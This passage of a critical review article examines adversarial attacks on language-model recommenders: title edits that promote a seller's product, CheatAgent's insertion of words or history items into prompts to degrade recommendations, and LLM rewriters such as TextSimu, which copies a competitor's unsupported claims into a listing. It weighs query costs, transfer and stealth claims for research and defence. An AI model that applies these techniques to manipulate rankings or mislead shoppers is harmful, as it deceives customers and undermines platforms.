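Popular items benefited more. TextFooler added 0.024 to the exposure of the 150 most popular beauty products, against 0.015 for the 150 least popular. Popular items also gained more in the other two categories, but by a smaller margin. Attacks on popular items needed fewer queries for toys and sports goods, but three of the four attacks needed more for beauty products, contrary to the paper's claim that popular items need fewer. Even TextFooler's smallest gain for unpopular items, 0.005 on sports goods, was nearly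 twice the exposure of an average item in that category.

### The other victims, and attacks made on a different model

Purchasing propensity also rose on the other three models. The table gives TextFooler's results.

| Victim | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | 0.351 → 0.428 | 0.082 → 0.250 | 0.261 → 0.525 |
| TALLRec | 0.040 → 0.109 | 0.057 → 0.172 | 0.555 → 0.710 |
| CoLLM | 0.578 → 0.656 | 0.225 → 0.387 | 0.384 → 0.576 |

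The CoLLM figures come from the comparison with fake accounts, because the paper's detailed table for CoLLM repeats the numbers for P5. CoLLM's click information did not visibly protect it. In absolute terms, its propensity rose slightly more than TALLRec's in all three categories. But both models were weak recommenders here, with clean AUCs between 0.56 and 0.59, so CoLLM's click information may have contributed little to its recommendations.

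A seller who can't query the platform could write a title that works on her own model and hope it also works on the platform's. Zhang and colleagues tested this with TextFooler on RecFormer, TALLRec and CoLLM. For beauty products, titles made against CoLLM raised TALLRec's propensity from 0.159 to 0.211, and titles made against TALLRec raised CoLLM's from 0.216 to 0.273. In the other two categories, transfer between these two models produced gains of 6% to 17%. Transfer achieves far less than a direct attack, but it requires no queries to the victim model.

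Edited titles reduced exposure in every case when they were transferred between RecFormer and either TALLRec or CoLLM. For example, titles made against TALLRec cut the exposure of beauty products on RecFormer from 0.00144 to 0.00040. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the edits transfer only between recommenders that share a backbone, the pretrained language model inside the recommender. TALLRec and CoLLM both use LLaMA, while RecFormer uses Longformer.

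That conclusion rests on a single pair of models. TALLRec and CoLLM also have nearly the same prompt and both answer a yes-or-no question, whereas RecFormer compares vectors. Any of these similarities could explain the transfer. Separating them would require testing two LLaMA recommenders with different designs, or two similar designs with different backbones. The seller may not know these details of the platform's recommender, and a wrong guess could leave her item worse off.

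Edits carried over more reliably between two tasks on the same model. Titles the program optimised for P5's yes-or-no recommendation task also raised the item's score by 1% to 14% when P5 had to predict the next purchase. The paper calls this strong transfer, which seems overstated, since direct attacks on beauty products produced gains of 150% or more.

### Whether anyone would notice

The word "stealthy" in the paper's title covers two claims. The first is that the recommender's overall accuracy barely changes. The figures support this, but editing one title among 12,101 could hardly affect the average anyway. The second is that shoppers and platforms would find the edited titles acceptable or not notice the edits.

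The evidence for this consists of automatic scores. Two of them compare the old and new titles: cosine similarity, and ROUGE, which measures how many words they share. The third, perplexity, measures how improbable the title is to GPT-Neo, an open language model, so a lower value should mean more fluent text. On beauty products, TextFooler's titles had a similarity of 0.82 and a ROUGE score of 0.64, and their perplexity rose from 612 to 961. DeepWordBug's misspellings raised perplexity to 2,262.

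Perplexity is a doubtful measure for product titles, which are mostly strings of brand names and sizes. The *original* toy titles had an average of 4,060, almost seven times that of the original beauty titles. TextFooler's edits lowered the average for both toys and sports goods, as if they had improved the writing. The examples in the paper give a different impression:

| Original wording | Edited wording | Method | Exposure |
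|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy Hair Nutrition | Healthy Hair Nourishment | TextFooler | 0.0321 → 0.1438 |
| Toeless Grippy Yoga Socks | Toeless Grippy Yoga Sock | TextFooler | 0.0017 → 0.0111 |
| Fun-2-Learn Smart Tablet | Fun-2-Learn Canny Table | TextFooler | 0.0076 → 0.0768 |
| Polypropylene Karambit Training Knife | a Karambit Training Knife | BERT-Attack | 0.0014 → 0.0095 |
| Theratin Shampoo amp; Humectin | Theratin Shampoo makeup; Humectin | BERT-Attack | 0.0014 → 0.0483 |

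Nobody would question the first two edits. "Canny Table" is a serious problem for a seller of tablets, because it describes a different product and removes a word that customers search for. "Shampoo makeup" is also confusing, even though catalogues already contain some garbled text, such as the broken web code ("amp;") in the original shampoo title. GPT-3.5's rewrites read much better, but one changed the Fisher-Price tablet's title to "Interactive Learning Tablet for Kids", which omits the brand.

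Zhang and colleagues don't report testing the titles on people, and exposure doesn't measure whether anyone clicks. In *Get the Agents Drunk*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) object that changes to titles are hard to hide because titles are short and shoppers see them all the time. The misspellings are also easy to undo. Correcting the titles with GPT-3.5 removed most of the gains from DeepWordBug and PuncAttack, though TextFooler and BERT-Attack kept most of theirs.

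### The queries a seller would have to make

Zhang and colleagues concede that querying a live platform is difficult, and it is harder than one would guess from the query counts. Each query seems to test a new title on a random tenth of the users. For beauty products, that is 2,236 people, so 104 queries produce more than 230,000 recommendation lists. On a live site, the seller would have to publish 104 titles one after another, wait each time for the platform to process the change, and then somehow see the lists of thousands of customers.

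For RecFormer, she wouldn't need the probabilities, because the exposure rate is calculated by counting the lists that include the item. But she couldn't replace the sample with a few test accounts. With 20 accounts, an item with an exposure rate of 0.00458 appears on an average of 0.09 lists, and one with a rate of 0.02844 appears on 0.57. She would usually see no difference between her original title and the best title TextFooler could find, let alone between two intermediate versions. The attack is therefore much more practical for an insider, or someone with a close copy of the model, than for an ordinary seller.

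### Later tests

Later researchers used these attacks as baselines for their own, often under harder conditions, and mostly found them weaker than first reported. Those figures also deserve caution, because researchers proposing a new attack have some incentive to show a weak baseline.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, tested four recommenders that represent items only by their text. They targeted unpopular items and included the altered text in the training data. Plain TextFooler put beauty products on the top-50 lists of 0.12% of RecFormer's users. Their TextRecAttack, which searches greedily for edits that improve the recommendation result, reached 2.94%, close to the 2.84% from 2024. This description matches the attack of Zhang and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues also write that it requires fake interactions, which the original doesn't. TextRecAttack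 was less successful in other tests, reaching 0.46% for beauty products on MoRec, a recommender that relies less on text, and 0.96% for musical instruments and 0.44% for office products on RecFormer.

*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the four text attacks from the public 2024 code on a recommender built on a newer language model, the three-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2. The researchers chose five of the least popular items as targets and retrained the recommender on the edited titles. On beauty products, the exposure rate without an attack was 0.032%, or roughly 13 of 40,226 users. TextFooler halved it and DeepWordBug left it unchanged. On the game platform Steam, all four attacks raised the rate, but the best only raised it from 0.084% to 0.127%. The unpopular targets probably explain part of the difference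 from the 2024 results, and the retraining may too.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the attacks transfer between models. They applied all six methods, including the added praise and the GPT rewrite, to item *descriptions* and tuned the edits on LLaMA-3-8B. They then tried the edited descriptions on recommenders that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and ranked ten items for each user. On one version of the system, TextFooler raised the share of users with the target CD in first place from 4% to 16%. On another, all six attacks lowered the equivalent share for musical instruments. The figures imply only about 100 users per test, so many of the differences amount to two or three people. Still, one would expect such erratic results if an edit's effect depends on the particular model.

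The closest test on more capable models used shopping agents, which choose a product for a customer without using a purchase history. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a page of eight products. GPT-4.1, acting for one seller, was given each product's share of the agents' choices and rewrote that seller's listing once, under instructions not to invent features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change wasn't statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of product category and buyer, but in one case the share rose by 23.6 points. This is a much better result than GPT-3.5's blind rewrites achieved on RecFormer, and it took one attempt instead of a hundred. However, a product has far more to gain when it competes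 with seven others than when it is one of twelve thousand.

Wording may also matter more for these agents than it did for RecFormer. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that claims of authority, such as a famous laboratory's name, reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at selecting academic papers by as much as 32.5%. In the shopping tests, authority claims, marketing language and statements about an item's popularity also made the models' choices significantly less reliable.

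## Degrading recommendations by inserting words or history items (2024)

CheatAgent, which Ning and colleagues presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2024, is an untargeted evasion attack. It adds up to three words or items to one user's prompt so that the recommender offers that user irrelevant items, whereas a seller who edits a title wants the shop's other recommendations to stay the same. A second language model, which the paper calls an agent, proposes what to add.

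### Two operations under one budget

The attacker has probability access but knows nothing about the victim's architecture, parameters or gradients. Her objective is

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta:\;\lVert \hat{X}-X\rVert_0 \le \Delta}\; \mathcal{L}(\hat{X}, Y),$$

where $\hat{X}$ is again the altered prompt and the budget $\Delta$ is 3. The formula measures the change by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. This doesn't quite fit, because one insertion shifts everything after it, so the experiments simply count the insertions.

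There are two ways to make an insertion. If $\mathbb{I}(\cdot,\delta|s)$ means "insert $\delta$ at position $s$", the attacker can add words to the prompt template,

$$\hat{X} = [\mathbb{I}(P,\delta|s);\, u;\, V^{u}],$$

or add items to the user's history,

$$\hat{X} = [P;\, u;\, \mathbb{I}(V^{u},\delta|s)].$$

For User_637, inserting a word might change the prompt "What is the top recommended item" to "What is the top lamp recommended item". Inserting a history item might add an extra film right after item_1009. Only word insertion requires control over the platform's own wording.

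In the experiments, the program can make at most three insertions, counting words and items together, and it chooses whichever positions look most promising. The published results don't break down the damage by type of insertion, which makes the threat harder to judge because inserting words and inserting items require very different kinds of access.

### From masked tokens to three insertions

The program first looks for the positions where an insertion should do the most harm. It masks each word in turn to compute that word's importance $I_i$, and keeps the three positions with the highest scores. In the history, it masks two neighbouring items at once and makes the insertion between them.

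The agent then generates the text or items to insert. The agent is T5, the text-to-text model from which P5 was built. For a position in the template, T5 is given the original prompt and the target prediction, and is instructed to generate a few letters or words that would change the prediction. For a position in the history, it is given the user's past items and instructed to generate items that would *not* interest the user.

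T5 starts without information specific to the victim, so its first proposals may be poor. Ning and colleagues therefore put a prefix, a set of trainable vectors, in front of the instruction to influence what T5 generates. They leave T5's own parameters unchanged because retraining the whole model for each attack would be slow.

The program starts with $k = 10$ random prefixes and generates $n = 10$ candidates with each. It inserts the 100 candidates one at a time and records the victim's loss for each. The prefix that produced the most damaging candidate becomes the starting prefix $\mathcal{F}_0$, and the loss that this candidate caused becomes the benchmark $\mathcal{L}^{max}$.

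Next comes the tuning. T5 generates new candidates with the current prefix, and each candidate $\delta_j$ gets a label $\mathbb{T}(\delta_j)$, which is 1 if its loss reaches the benchmark and −1 if it doesn't. The program then adjusts the prefix to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{F}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{T}(\delta_j)\cdot \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}(\mathcal{F}\oplus\mathcal{P},\, \delta_j),$$

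where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of T5 generating $\delta_j$ from the prefix $\mathcal{F}$ and the instruction $\mathcal{P}$. The adjustment makes T5 more likely to repeat successful candidates and less likely to repeat the others. The gradients run only through the attacker's own copy of T5, so the victim has to supply nothing except probabilities. There are at most five rounds. Since the benchmark is the best of 100 attempts, most candidates probably fail it, and the prefix mainly learns what to avoid.

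Finally, the program chooses the candidate with the highest value of

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbb{I}(X,\delta|s), Y) + \lambda\cdot \text{Sim}(\mathbb{I}(X,\delta|s), X),$$

where Sim is the cosine similarity between the altered and original prompts, according to a separate embedding model. This is meant to balance damage against stealth. But $\lambda$ is 0.01 and a cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the second term adds at most 0.01 to a loss that may be 2 or 3. In practice, it can only decide near-ties.

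### One user and one insertion

Suppose User_637 has a history of four items (item_1009, item_2210, item_3388 and item_4045), and the victim model's loss on the correct answer, item_1072, is 1.20. All the losses in this example are invented.

| Masked part | Loss | Rise from 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| item_3388 and item_4045 | 2.02 | 0.82 |
| item_1009 and item_2210 | 1.71 | 0.51 |
| "interacted" | 1.44 | 0.24 |
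| item_2210 and item_3388 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| "top" | 1.22 | 0.02 |

The three chosen positions are the gap before item_4045, the gap after item_1009, and the place beside "interacted". At the first gap, the best of the initial 100 candidates is item_0511, which raises the loss to 2.30. T5 then generates ten more items. One of them, item_0518, raises the loss to 2.41 and counts as a success, while the other nine give losses below 2.30 and count as failures. The program uses these results to adjust the prefix and tries again.

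Suppose the last batch contains item_0518, with a loss of 2.410 and a similarity of 0.991, and item_0740, with a loss of 2.405 and a similarity of 0.999. Their final values are 2.4199 and 2.4150, so the program selects item_0518, although it changes the prompt's embedding slightly more. This one insertion lowers the typical probability of each token in the right answer from 0.30 to 0.09. The program then moves on to the other two positions.

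With the default settings, each position takes an estimated 100 queries for the starting prefixes and 50 for five rounds of tuning, plus perhaps ten for a final batch. Three positions therefore take 450 to 480 queries, and masking adds one for each word or pair of items. Ning and colleagues report a similar number, 490 queries per altered prompt, taking 4.5 seconds. For TALLRec, they use six prefixes and twelve candidates, which requires about 400 queries plus masking.

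Each altered prompt works for only one user, so attacking all 6,040 users in the MovieLens data would take about three million queries. A platform testing its own model could do this in under eight hours at the reported speed, but an outsider could hardly send that many requests without attracting attention.

### Results on P5

The experiments used film ratings from MovieLens-1M, listening histories from the music service Last.fm, and shopping records from Taobao. Ning and colleagues allowed every method three insertions. The table shows the ASR on H@5 when P5 uses sequential item numbers.

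| Method | What it adds | MovieLens | LastFM | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | Items at random places in the history | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Random words | Words at random places in the prompt | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hand-written "not" | "What is *not* the top recommended item" | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Reinforcement learning | Insertions from a trained attacker | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
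| Untuned language model | Its suggestions, at the end of the prompt | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| BAE | BERT's suggestions, near important words | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Genetic algorithm | Evolved text, at the end of the prompt | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| CheatAgent | T5's suggestions, at influential positions | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.31 |

On MovieLens, CheatAgent cut H@5, the share of users whose top five recommendations included the right film, from 0.2116 to 0.0614. Among 6,040 users, that is a drop from about 1,278 people to about 371. The genetic algorithm reduced the number to about 501.

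The most revealing baseline adds a hand-written "not" to the question, making it "What is not the top recommended item". P5's accuracy on MovieLens fell by only 6%, slightly less than it did with random words, although a model that used the meaning of the question should give a completely different answer. P5 has learned to produce item numbers after a few fixed templates, and it seems to use the template mainly as a cue for the task. Attackers therefore have few ways to mislead it with plain English.

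The MovieLens results weaken the paper's case for giving the attacker a language model's general knowledge. In this version of P5, the history is a list of item numbers, so T5 has no information about whether item_4045 is a comedy or a war film. The genetic algorithm, which has no knowledge of language, starts with 50 candidates and improves them over ten rounds. On MovieLens it did about as well as the version of CheatAgent without a trainable prefix, which reached 0.60. Search with feedback probably explains most of the damage on this dataset.

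The genetic algorithm was much less reliable in other settings. When the films had random instead of sequential numbers, its ASR fell to 0.24, while CheatAgent's fell only to 0.58. On Taobao, the genetic algorithm's ASR stayed below 0.10 with both kinds of numbering. A platform that tested its recommender with this method alone could therefore greatly overestimate the recommender's safety.

Word-level attacks were generally weak on Taobao. Inserting three random items into the history did more damage there than the genetic algorithm, BAE, reinforcement learning or the untuned language model. The gap was wider with random item numbers, where random items scored 0.18 and BAE, the best of those four, scored 0.08. CheatAgent's lead on Taobao may therefore come partly from its freedom to insert items. Testing an attack that searched for the most damaging items and left the template alone would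 have settled this, but the only pure item attack in the comparison picks its items at random.

The reinforcement-learning attacker did poorly on every dataset with sequential numbers except LastFM, although it used 501 queries. The genetic algorithm used 550 and BAE only 151, so BAE had fewer chances to find a damaging edit. BAE's total equals 50 candidates at each of three positions plus one query for the original prompt, which leaves out the masking queries it also needs.

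It isn't clear why recommendations on Taobao were so much harder to degrade. Even CheatAgent reduced H@5 there only from 0.142 to 0.099, so more than two thirds of the correct recommendations remained.

### Thirteen users on LastFM

CheatAgent's ASR is almost the same on LastFM (0.70) as on MovieLens, but the LastFM figure is based on far fewer cases. P5's clean H@5 on LastFM was only 0.0404. All the published LastFM rates are multiples of about 0.00092, which implies about 1,090 test users. The right item was therefore in the top five for 44 users before the attack and 13 after it.

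A fall from 44 people with a correct recommendation to 13 is too large to dismiss as chance. The ranking of the better methods is less certain, since BAE left 18 people with a correct recommendation and CheatAgent without its prefix left 15. Each person is worth 0.023 of ASR. Random words raised the number of people with a correct recommendation by one, so their ASR in the table is negative.

With random item numbers, P5 started with just 14 hits. It was right only about 1% of the time, so an attacker would have little to gain by degrading it. BAE reduced the hits to five and CheatAgent only to 11, for ASRs of 0.64 and 0.21, while the untuned language model increased them to 18. Ning and colleagues explain CheatAgent's poor result by saying that such a weak victim gives too little useful feedback for tuning. That may be right, but 14 hits are too few to rule out luck.

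### Position, content and tuning

Ning and colleagues also ran versions of the attack with parts missing. These are the results for H@5 with sequential numbers:

| Version | MovieLens | LastFM | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CheatAgent | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Random content at influential positions | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| T5's content at random positions | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| T5 without a prefix | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
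| Random starting prefix, then tuning | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Best starting prefix, no tuning | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

The attack needed both well-chosen positions and T5's suggestions. Putting the suggestions at random positions cut the ASR by almost half on MovieLens and by nearly two thirds on Taobao, where they did no more harm than random items did. Random content at well-chosen positions also reached an ASR of only 0.11.

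Tuning the prefixes contributed much less. It raised the ASR on MovieLens from 0.66 to 0.71, affected one more user on LastFM, and made no difference to H@5 on Taobao. On two of the three datasets, tuning from a random starting prefix was slightly worse than using no prefix. More of the benefit seems to come from trying ten prefixes at the start, which gives the program 100 candidates to choose from. The attack also grew stronger when Ning and colleagues increased $n$, the number of candidates per prefix, but changed little when they varied $k$, the number of prefixes. A simpler attacker that generated many candidates at well-chosen positions and kept the most damaging one might do almost as well as the full method.

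### TALLRec and the measure of stealth

The second victim was TALLRec, which Ning and colleagues trained on a text version of MovieLens. Its prompts contain film titles, so T5's general knowledge could be more useful than with P5's numbers. TALLRec's data preparation splits long histories into many near-duplicates, so the researchers tested a random sample of 1,000 users. They plot AUC and ASR for each method and report that CheatAgent also worked on TALLRec, despite its differences from P5.

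This kind of attack could in principle push the AUC below 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. The program has access to the correct answer for each case, so it can lower the probability of "yes" for films the user liked and raise it for films the user disliked. A low AUC would then partly reflect the attacker's access to the answers.

Ning and colleagues support their claim of stealth by comparing embeddings of the original and altered prompts. All methods left the prompts very similar to the originals, as one would expect with three insertions. Inserting random items changed the prompts least, followed by CheatAgent. They conclude that insertions into the history are harder to notice than insertions into the template.

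This is a weak test for prompts full of item numbers, because a general-purpose embedding model has no information about what "item_2210" refers to and would produce similar embeddings for a film that suits the user's taste and one that doesn't. Who might notice the attack also depends on whether it changes the template or the history. Users never see the template, but an engineer could find an inserted word by comparing it with the stored version. Users can often see their own histories, but they might well mistake three unfamiliar films in a long list for ones they had clicked on and forgotten.

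### Does the order of the history matter?

CheatAgent masks pairs of items in the user's history and inserts the new item between them. A variant that masked single items and inserted the new one beside the most important item had a lower ASR, at 0.67 instead of 0.71 on MovieLens and 0.26 instead of 0.31 on Taobao. On LastFM, the difference was one user. Ning and colleagues suggest that the order of a user's choices strongly influences the recommendations, and that inserting an item between an important pair breaks up the sequence.

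Other experiments cast doubt on this explanation. *Lost in Sequence* (2025) fed shuffled histories to recommenders trained on correctly ordered ones. If a model uses the order, shuffling should make its recommendations worse. The paper concludes that existing language-model recommenders, including CoLLM, fail to capture the sequence, although CoLLM receives user vectors from a conventional sequential model. Shuffling also changed these systems' internal representations of users less than those of SASRec, a conventional sequential recommender. *Enhancing Temporal Sensitivity of Large Language Model for Recommendation with Counterfactual Tuning* (2025) cites this result as evidence that such recommenders capture little information about time.

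The two sets of findings may be compatible, because a change can have no effect on average and still have large effects on individual prompts. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) offers some support for this. It shuffled the histories of video-game customers and found that the average NDCG@10 of its language-model recommender stayed close to the original value. But the results varied much more than those of SASRec and BERT4Rec, another conventional model, and chronological order wasn't necessarily the best. A model can apparently react to the arrangement of the text without learning anything useful from it. An attacker who tests hundreds of variations on each prompt can exploit these reactions even if they cancel out across all users.

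Another possible explanation for the advantage of pairs is that masking two items removes more of the history than masking one, so it may better locate the part on which the prediction depends. The CheatAgent experiments don't isolate the effect of order, which would require rearranging the same items without adding any.

Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, ran a test of this kind, but on the list of candidates instead of the history. Their recommender receives 25 candidate items in one prompt and ranks them all. The attacker leaves the user's history in order, tries up to 50 random orders of the candidates, and keeps the one that gives a chosen item its best rank. On MovieLens, this moved 12% of the irrelevant items that ranked outside the top five on average into the top five. On Amazon books, the figure reached 57% for one model. Larger models weren't consistently safer.

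That is a promotion attack, and it requires a service that lets the client set the candidates' order. The attacker sees no probabilities and adds no text, so reordering the candidates can be enough to change a ranking. This makes the broader idea behind Ning and colleagues' explanation more plausible, though not necessarily their specific claim about preferences.

### Who could carry out the attack

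An ordinary customer or seller couldn't insert words into the template. Ning and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they call their assumptions "slightly strong" and describe the attacker as the recommender's own manager, designer or developer. On this reading, CheatAgent is a tool for testing a system before release. That use is reasonable and removes most of the difficulties with access, but the attacker in the paper's introduction is a malicious outsider.

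Zhao and colleagues made the objection more strongly in 2026. They argue that platforms keep both the model and the system prompt secret, and that research relying on direct access to the prompt is "fundamentally ill-posed". Their own attacker can create a few fake accounts and send a limited number of queries, but sees only the recommended items and has no direct access to the prompt.

The objection is fair for words in the template but not for inserted history items, which Zhao and colleagues leave out when they describe CheatAgent only as a way of changing the prompt. Someone who controls a user's session can add items without knowing the template, and the platform will copy them into the prompt. In 2013, forged YouTube views added items to users' histories without requiring their passwords.

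Adding history items needs less access, but the published method still requires capabilities that someone who stole a user's session wouldn't have. CheatAgent can insert items between older ones, whereas a forged click normally lands at the recent end of the history. The closest published figures to this case are probably those for random positions, where the ASR was 0.37 on MovieLens and 0.11 on Taobao, but these also include insertions into the template. The attacker would also have to read the model's probabilities, which a shop doesn't display. Each trial would leave another item in the history unless the attacker could delete it before the next one.

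The hardest requirement to meet is access to the correct answer $Y$, which a real attacker doesn't have. The program uses $Y$ at every stage, from masking to the final selection.

An attacker could use the recommender's first choice as a stand-in for the correct item and try to push it out of the list. But P5's first choice on MovieLens is wrong in at least 79% of cases, because the correct film is outside its top five that often. If the correct film ranks third, pushing out the first choice could move it up and improve the list.

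She could also look for the parts of the history that most influence the output, which she can measure without knowing $Y$. In *When History Misleads*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this reveals, using recommenders built on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B that receive both a history and a typed request, such as one for a quick vegetarian dinner. They masked 47,972 history entries one at a time and recorded how far the predicted probabilities moved in any direction, which an attacker could observe, and whether the probability of the right item rose or fell.

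The first effect barely predicted the second, with correlations of 0.045 for Llama and 0.002 for Gemma. The most influential entry was less than half a percentage point more likely than a random one to support the right item. When the model's first choice was wrong, entries that supported it tended slightly to count against the right item.

These were masking tests on a different type of recommender, so they don't measure how CheatAgent would perform without $Y$. They suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the answer could find the sensitive places in a history but still not know which changes would do harm. The published success rates are therefore probably an upper range, since they apply to a tester who has the answers. Nobody in this line of work seems to have measured how far the rates fall when the attacker has to guess.

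### Accidental clicks and deliberate ones

Ning and colleagues also argue that their results matter because users make similar changes by accident. A shopper might click on a product because of a catchy title, or a person with limited English might type an extra "a" in a request. A company should therefore know whether three additions can ruin its recommendations.

The results for random insertions are more relevant to accidents, because CheatAgent searches hundreds of candidates for the most harmful ones. Inserting three random items reduced P5's top-five hits on MovieLens by 3% when items were numbered sequentially and by 19% when they were numbered randomly. On Taobao, the reductions were 12% and 18%. These losses are worth fixing, but they are far smaller than the collapse CheatAgent caused on MovieLens.

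The survey by Wang and colleagues treats resistance to attacks and tolerance of noisy data as separate kinds of robustness, and the MovieLens figures support this distinction. Switching P5 from sequential to random item numbers made it six times as sensitive to random items but reduced the damage from CheatAgent from 0.71 to 0.58. A company that chose its item numbering using a noise test would have picked sequential numbers, which were more vulnerable to deliberate attack.

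Newer recommenders may be less sensitive to a random item in a user's history. In a control experiment, Yin and colleagues inserted a random item at each position in a user's history, which usually contained 30 items. An insertion helped if it raised both the right item's score and its lead over the first item outside the top ten. About two thirds of the requests had at least one position where a random item helped, but the median gain multiplied the ratio of the two items' probabilities by only about 1.02. The best deletion of an existing item typically multiplied that ratio by 1.26 to 1.29.

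The experiment measured the best outcome for each request, not the worst, so it can't rule out harmful insertions. It also covered only requests the model already answered well. Still, it gives some idea of scale, since one random item among thirty was a small disturbance that could move the result in either direction.

Noise seems to have a larger effect on recommenders' explanations of their choices. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, asked four language models to explain recommendations to 20 users of an artificial shop, before and after altering the users' histories. They scored the similarity of the two explanations from 0 to 1, using shared words, keywords, phrasing and length. The average score was 0.51, which they describe as moderate robustness. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.53, and the two smallest scored 0.49.

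It is unclear how much of this is due to the altered histories. One random item gave a similarity of 0.538 and five gave 0.526, although five should disturb a history far more. Language models often word the same explanation differently each time, and the study doesn't report the similarity of two explanations generated from the same history. If that were also close to 0.5, the noise would have had almost no effect on the explanations. The study also held the recommended item fixed, so it didn't test whether the noise would have changed the recommendation.

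A user's typed request may limit the damage from a corrupted history more than the size of the model does. Yin and colleagues tested requests that didn't conflict with the user's history, replacing the entire history with that of another user who had similar interests. The share of cases with the right item in the top ten fell by only 0.25 percentage points for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma, compared with overall rates of 6.9% and 7.9%. The borrowed histories matched the originals in length and broad categories, and a hostile replacement would presumably do more harm. But P5 receives only the history and a user number, so three bad entries can degrade its recommendations when they might not degrade those of a system that also receives the user's request.

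## Rewriting whole titles and descriptions with language models

In *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, Wang and colleagues point out that a merchant can openly replace a product's entire text. Merchants therefore have no particular reason to change only three or four words, unlike someone attacking a text classifier, who wants to hide the change. Preliminary tests in the paper also suggested that small edits were too weak. TextFooler and TextBugger, a similar attack that alters letters and words, put rarely recommended beauty products on no more than 0.1% of top-50 lists.

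From late 2024, researchers therefore dropped the perturbation budget and had language models write new text. The GPT-3.5 title rewrites of 2024 had already done this, but without information about what the recommender ranks highly, and their gains were small and unreliable. The newer methods give the rewriter some of that information. Wang and colleagues' TextSimu attack imitates popular items. *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024) introduced ATR-2FT, which trains a rewriter with the recommender's gradients. *LANCE* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns from headlines that rose or failed to rise after a rewrite.

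| Method | Needed from the platform | Needed for each new item |
|---|---|---|
| TextSimu | The text of popular items | Several published drafts and a count of recommendations for each |
| ATR-2FT | Parameters and gradients, or enough answers to train a surrogate | More fine-tuning, in the original version |
| LANCE | Rankings of thousands of rewritten articles | Nothing |

### Imitating popular items

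TextSimu first encodes the target's text and the texts of popular items with Gemma-2B, a small open language model, and picks the most similar popular item as the reference to copy. It then extracts keywords from the 50 most similar popular items with TextRank, an algorithm that links neighbouring words in a graph and scores a word highly if its neighbours also score highly. A language model removes the bland keywords, which leaves 20.

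Five agents then rewrite the target's text. Each is a copy of GPT-4o mini with an invented personality, such as a nature enthusiast or a lover of luxury, and has to bring the text close to the reference and include the keywords. The program merges the five versions, submits the result to the recommender, and checks whether the item now appears on more lists. In the discussion that follows, the program picks an agent at random and shows it the earlier drafts and the feedback. The agent either proposes a new version or declines. The process ends when the feedback meets a set target or the rounds run out. The attack has no loss function to train on and requires just list-only access.

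Wang and colleagues tested TextSimu on the same four text-only recommenders as TextFooler, choosing targets from the least popular 90% of items. On RecFormer, TextSimu put target beauty products on 7.4% of top-50 lists, musical instruments on 5.4% and office products on 1.3%, compared with 5.9%, 3.5% and 0.8% for ATR-2FT. On MoRec, which relies less on text, TextSimu reached 2.8% for beauty products and ATR-2FT reached 0.9%. These rates also include any effect of training on the new text.

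It's hard to tell which part of this procedure matters, because Wang and colleagues don't test a version without the keywords or the discussion. The quality of the model that writes the text seems to matter less than one might expect. With the small Gemma-2B in place of GPT-4o mini, the beauty figure on RecFormer fell only to 6.4%, and on a third recommender, UniSRec, it rose slightly. Llama-3-8B did better than GPT-4o mini on both recommenders.

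A cruder baseline, which replaces the target's text with that of a randomly chosen item, suggests why imitation works. It reached 0.64% on RecFormer, about five times TextFooler's result. RecFormer derives an item's vector entirely from its text, so a product with another product's description is recommended as that product would be. TextSimu makes a better choice of what to copy. Zhao and colleagues later applied the same idea to titles in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks*, using a surrogate model to find the items worth imitating.

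Copying also transfers claims that may be false. In the paper's worked example, the target is a three-pack of Suave lavender soap, and the reference is an artisanal French soap that its maker describes as "quad-milled". The original Suave text mentions a lavender scent, aloe vera and vitamin E. The final version describes a premium, handcrafted, eco-friendly bar that undergoes "a precise quad-milling process". Nothing in the original supports any of this. The milling claim comes from the competitor's listing, and one of the agents had suggested adding it. Wang and colleagues present the result as a success that retains the core information of the original.

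### Training a rewriter on the recommender's scores

ATR-2FT changes the rewriter itself, usually OPT-350M, an open model with 350 million parameters. The "2FT" stands for two-phase fine-tuning. In the first phase, the model trains on all the product descriptions in the dataset, which a seller could collect from public pages, so that it learns how listings in that category usually read. In the second, it minimises two losses together:

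$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{text} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{promotion}$$

The text loss is the ordinary penalty for predicting the wrong next word, and it's meant to keep the writing fluent and on topic. The promotion loss compares the target's score with the best score that each user gives to any item:

$$\mathcal{L}_{promotion} = \sum_{u}\sum_{i}\max\left(R^{max}_u - f(u,i) + m,\; 0\right)$$

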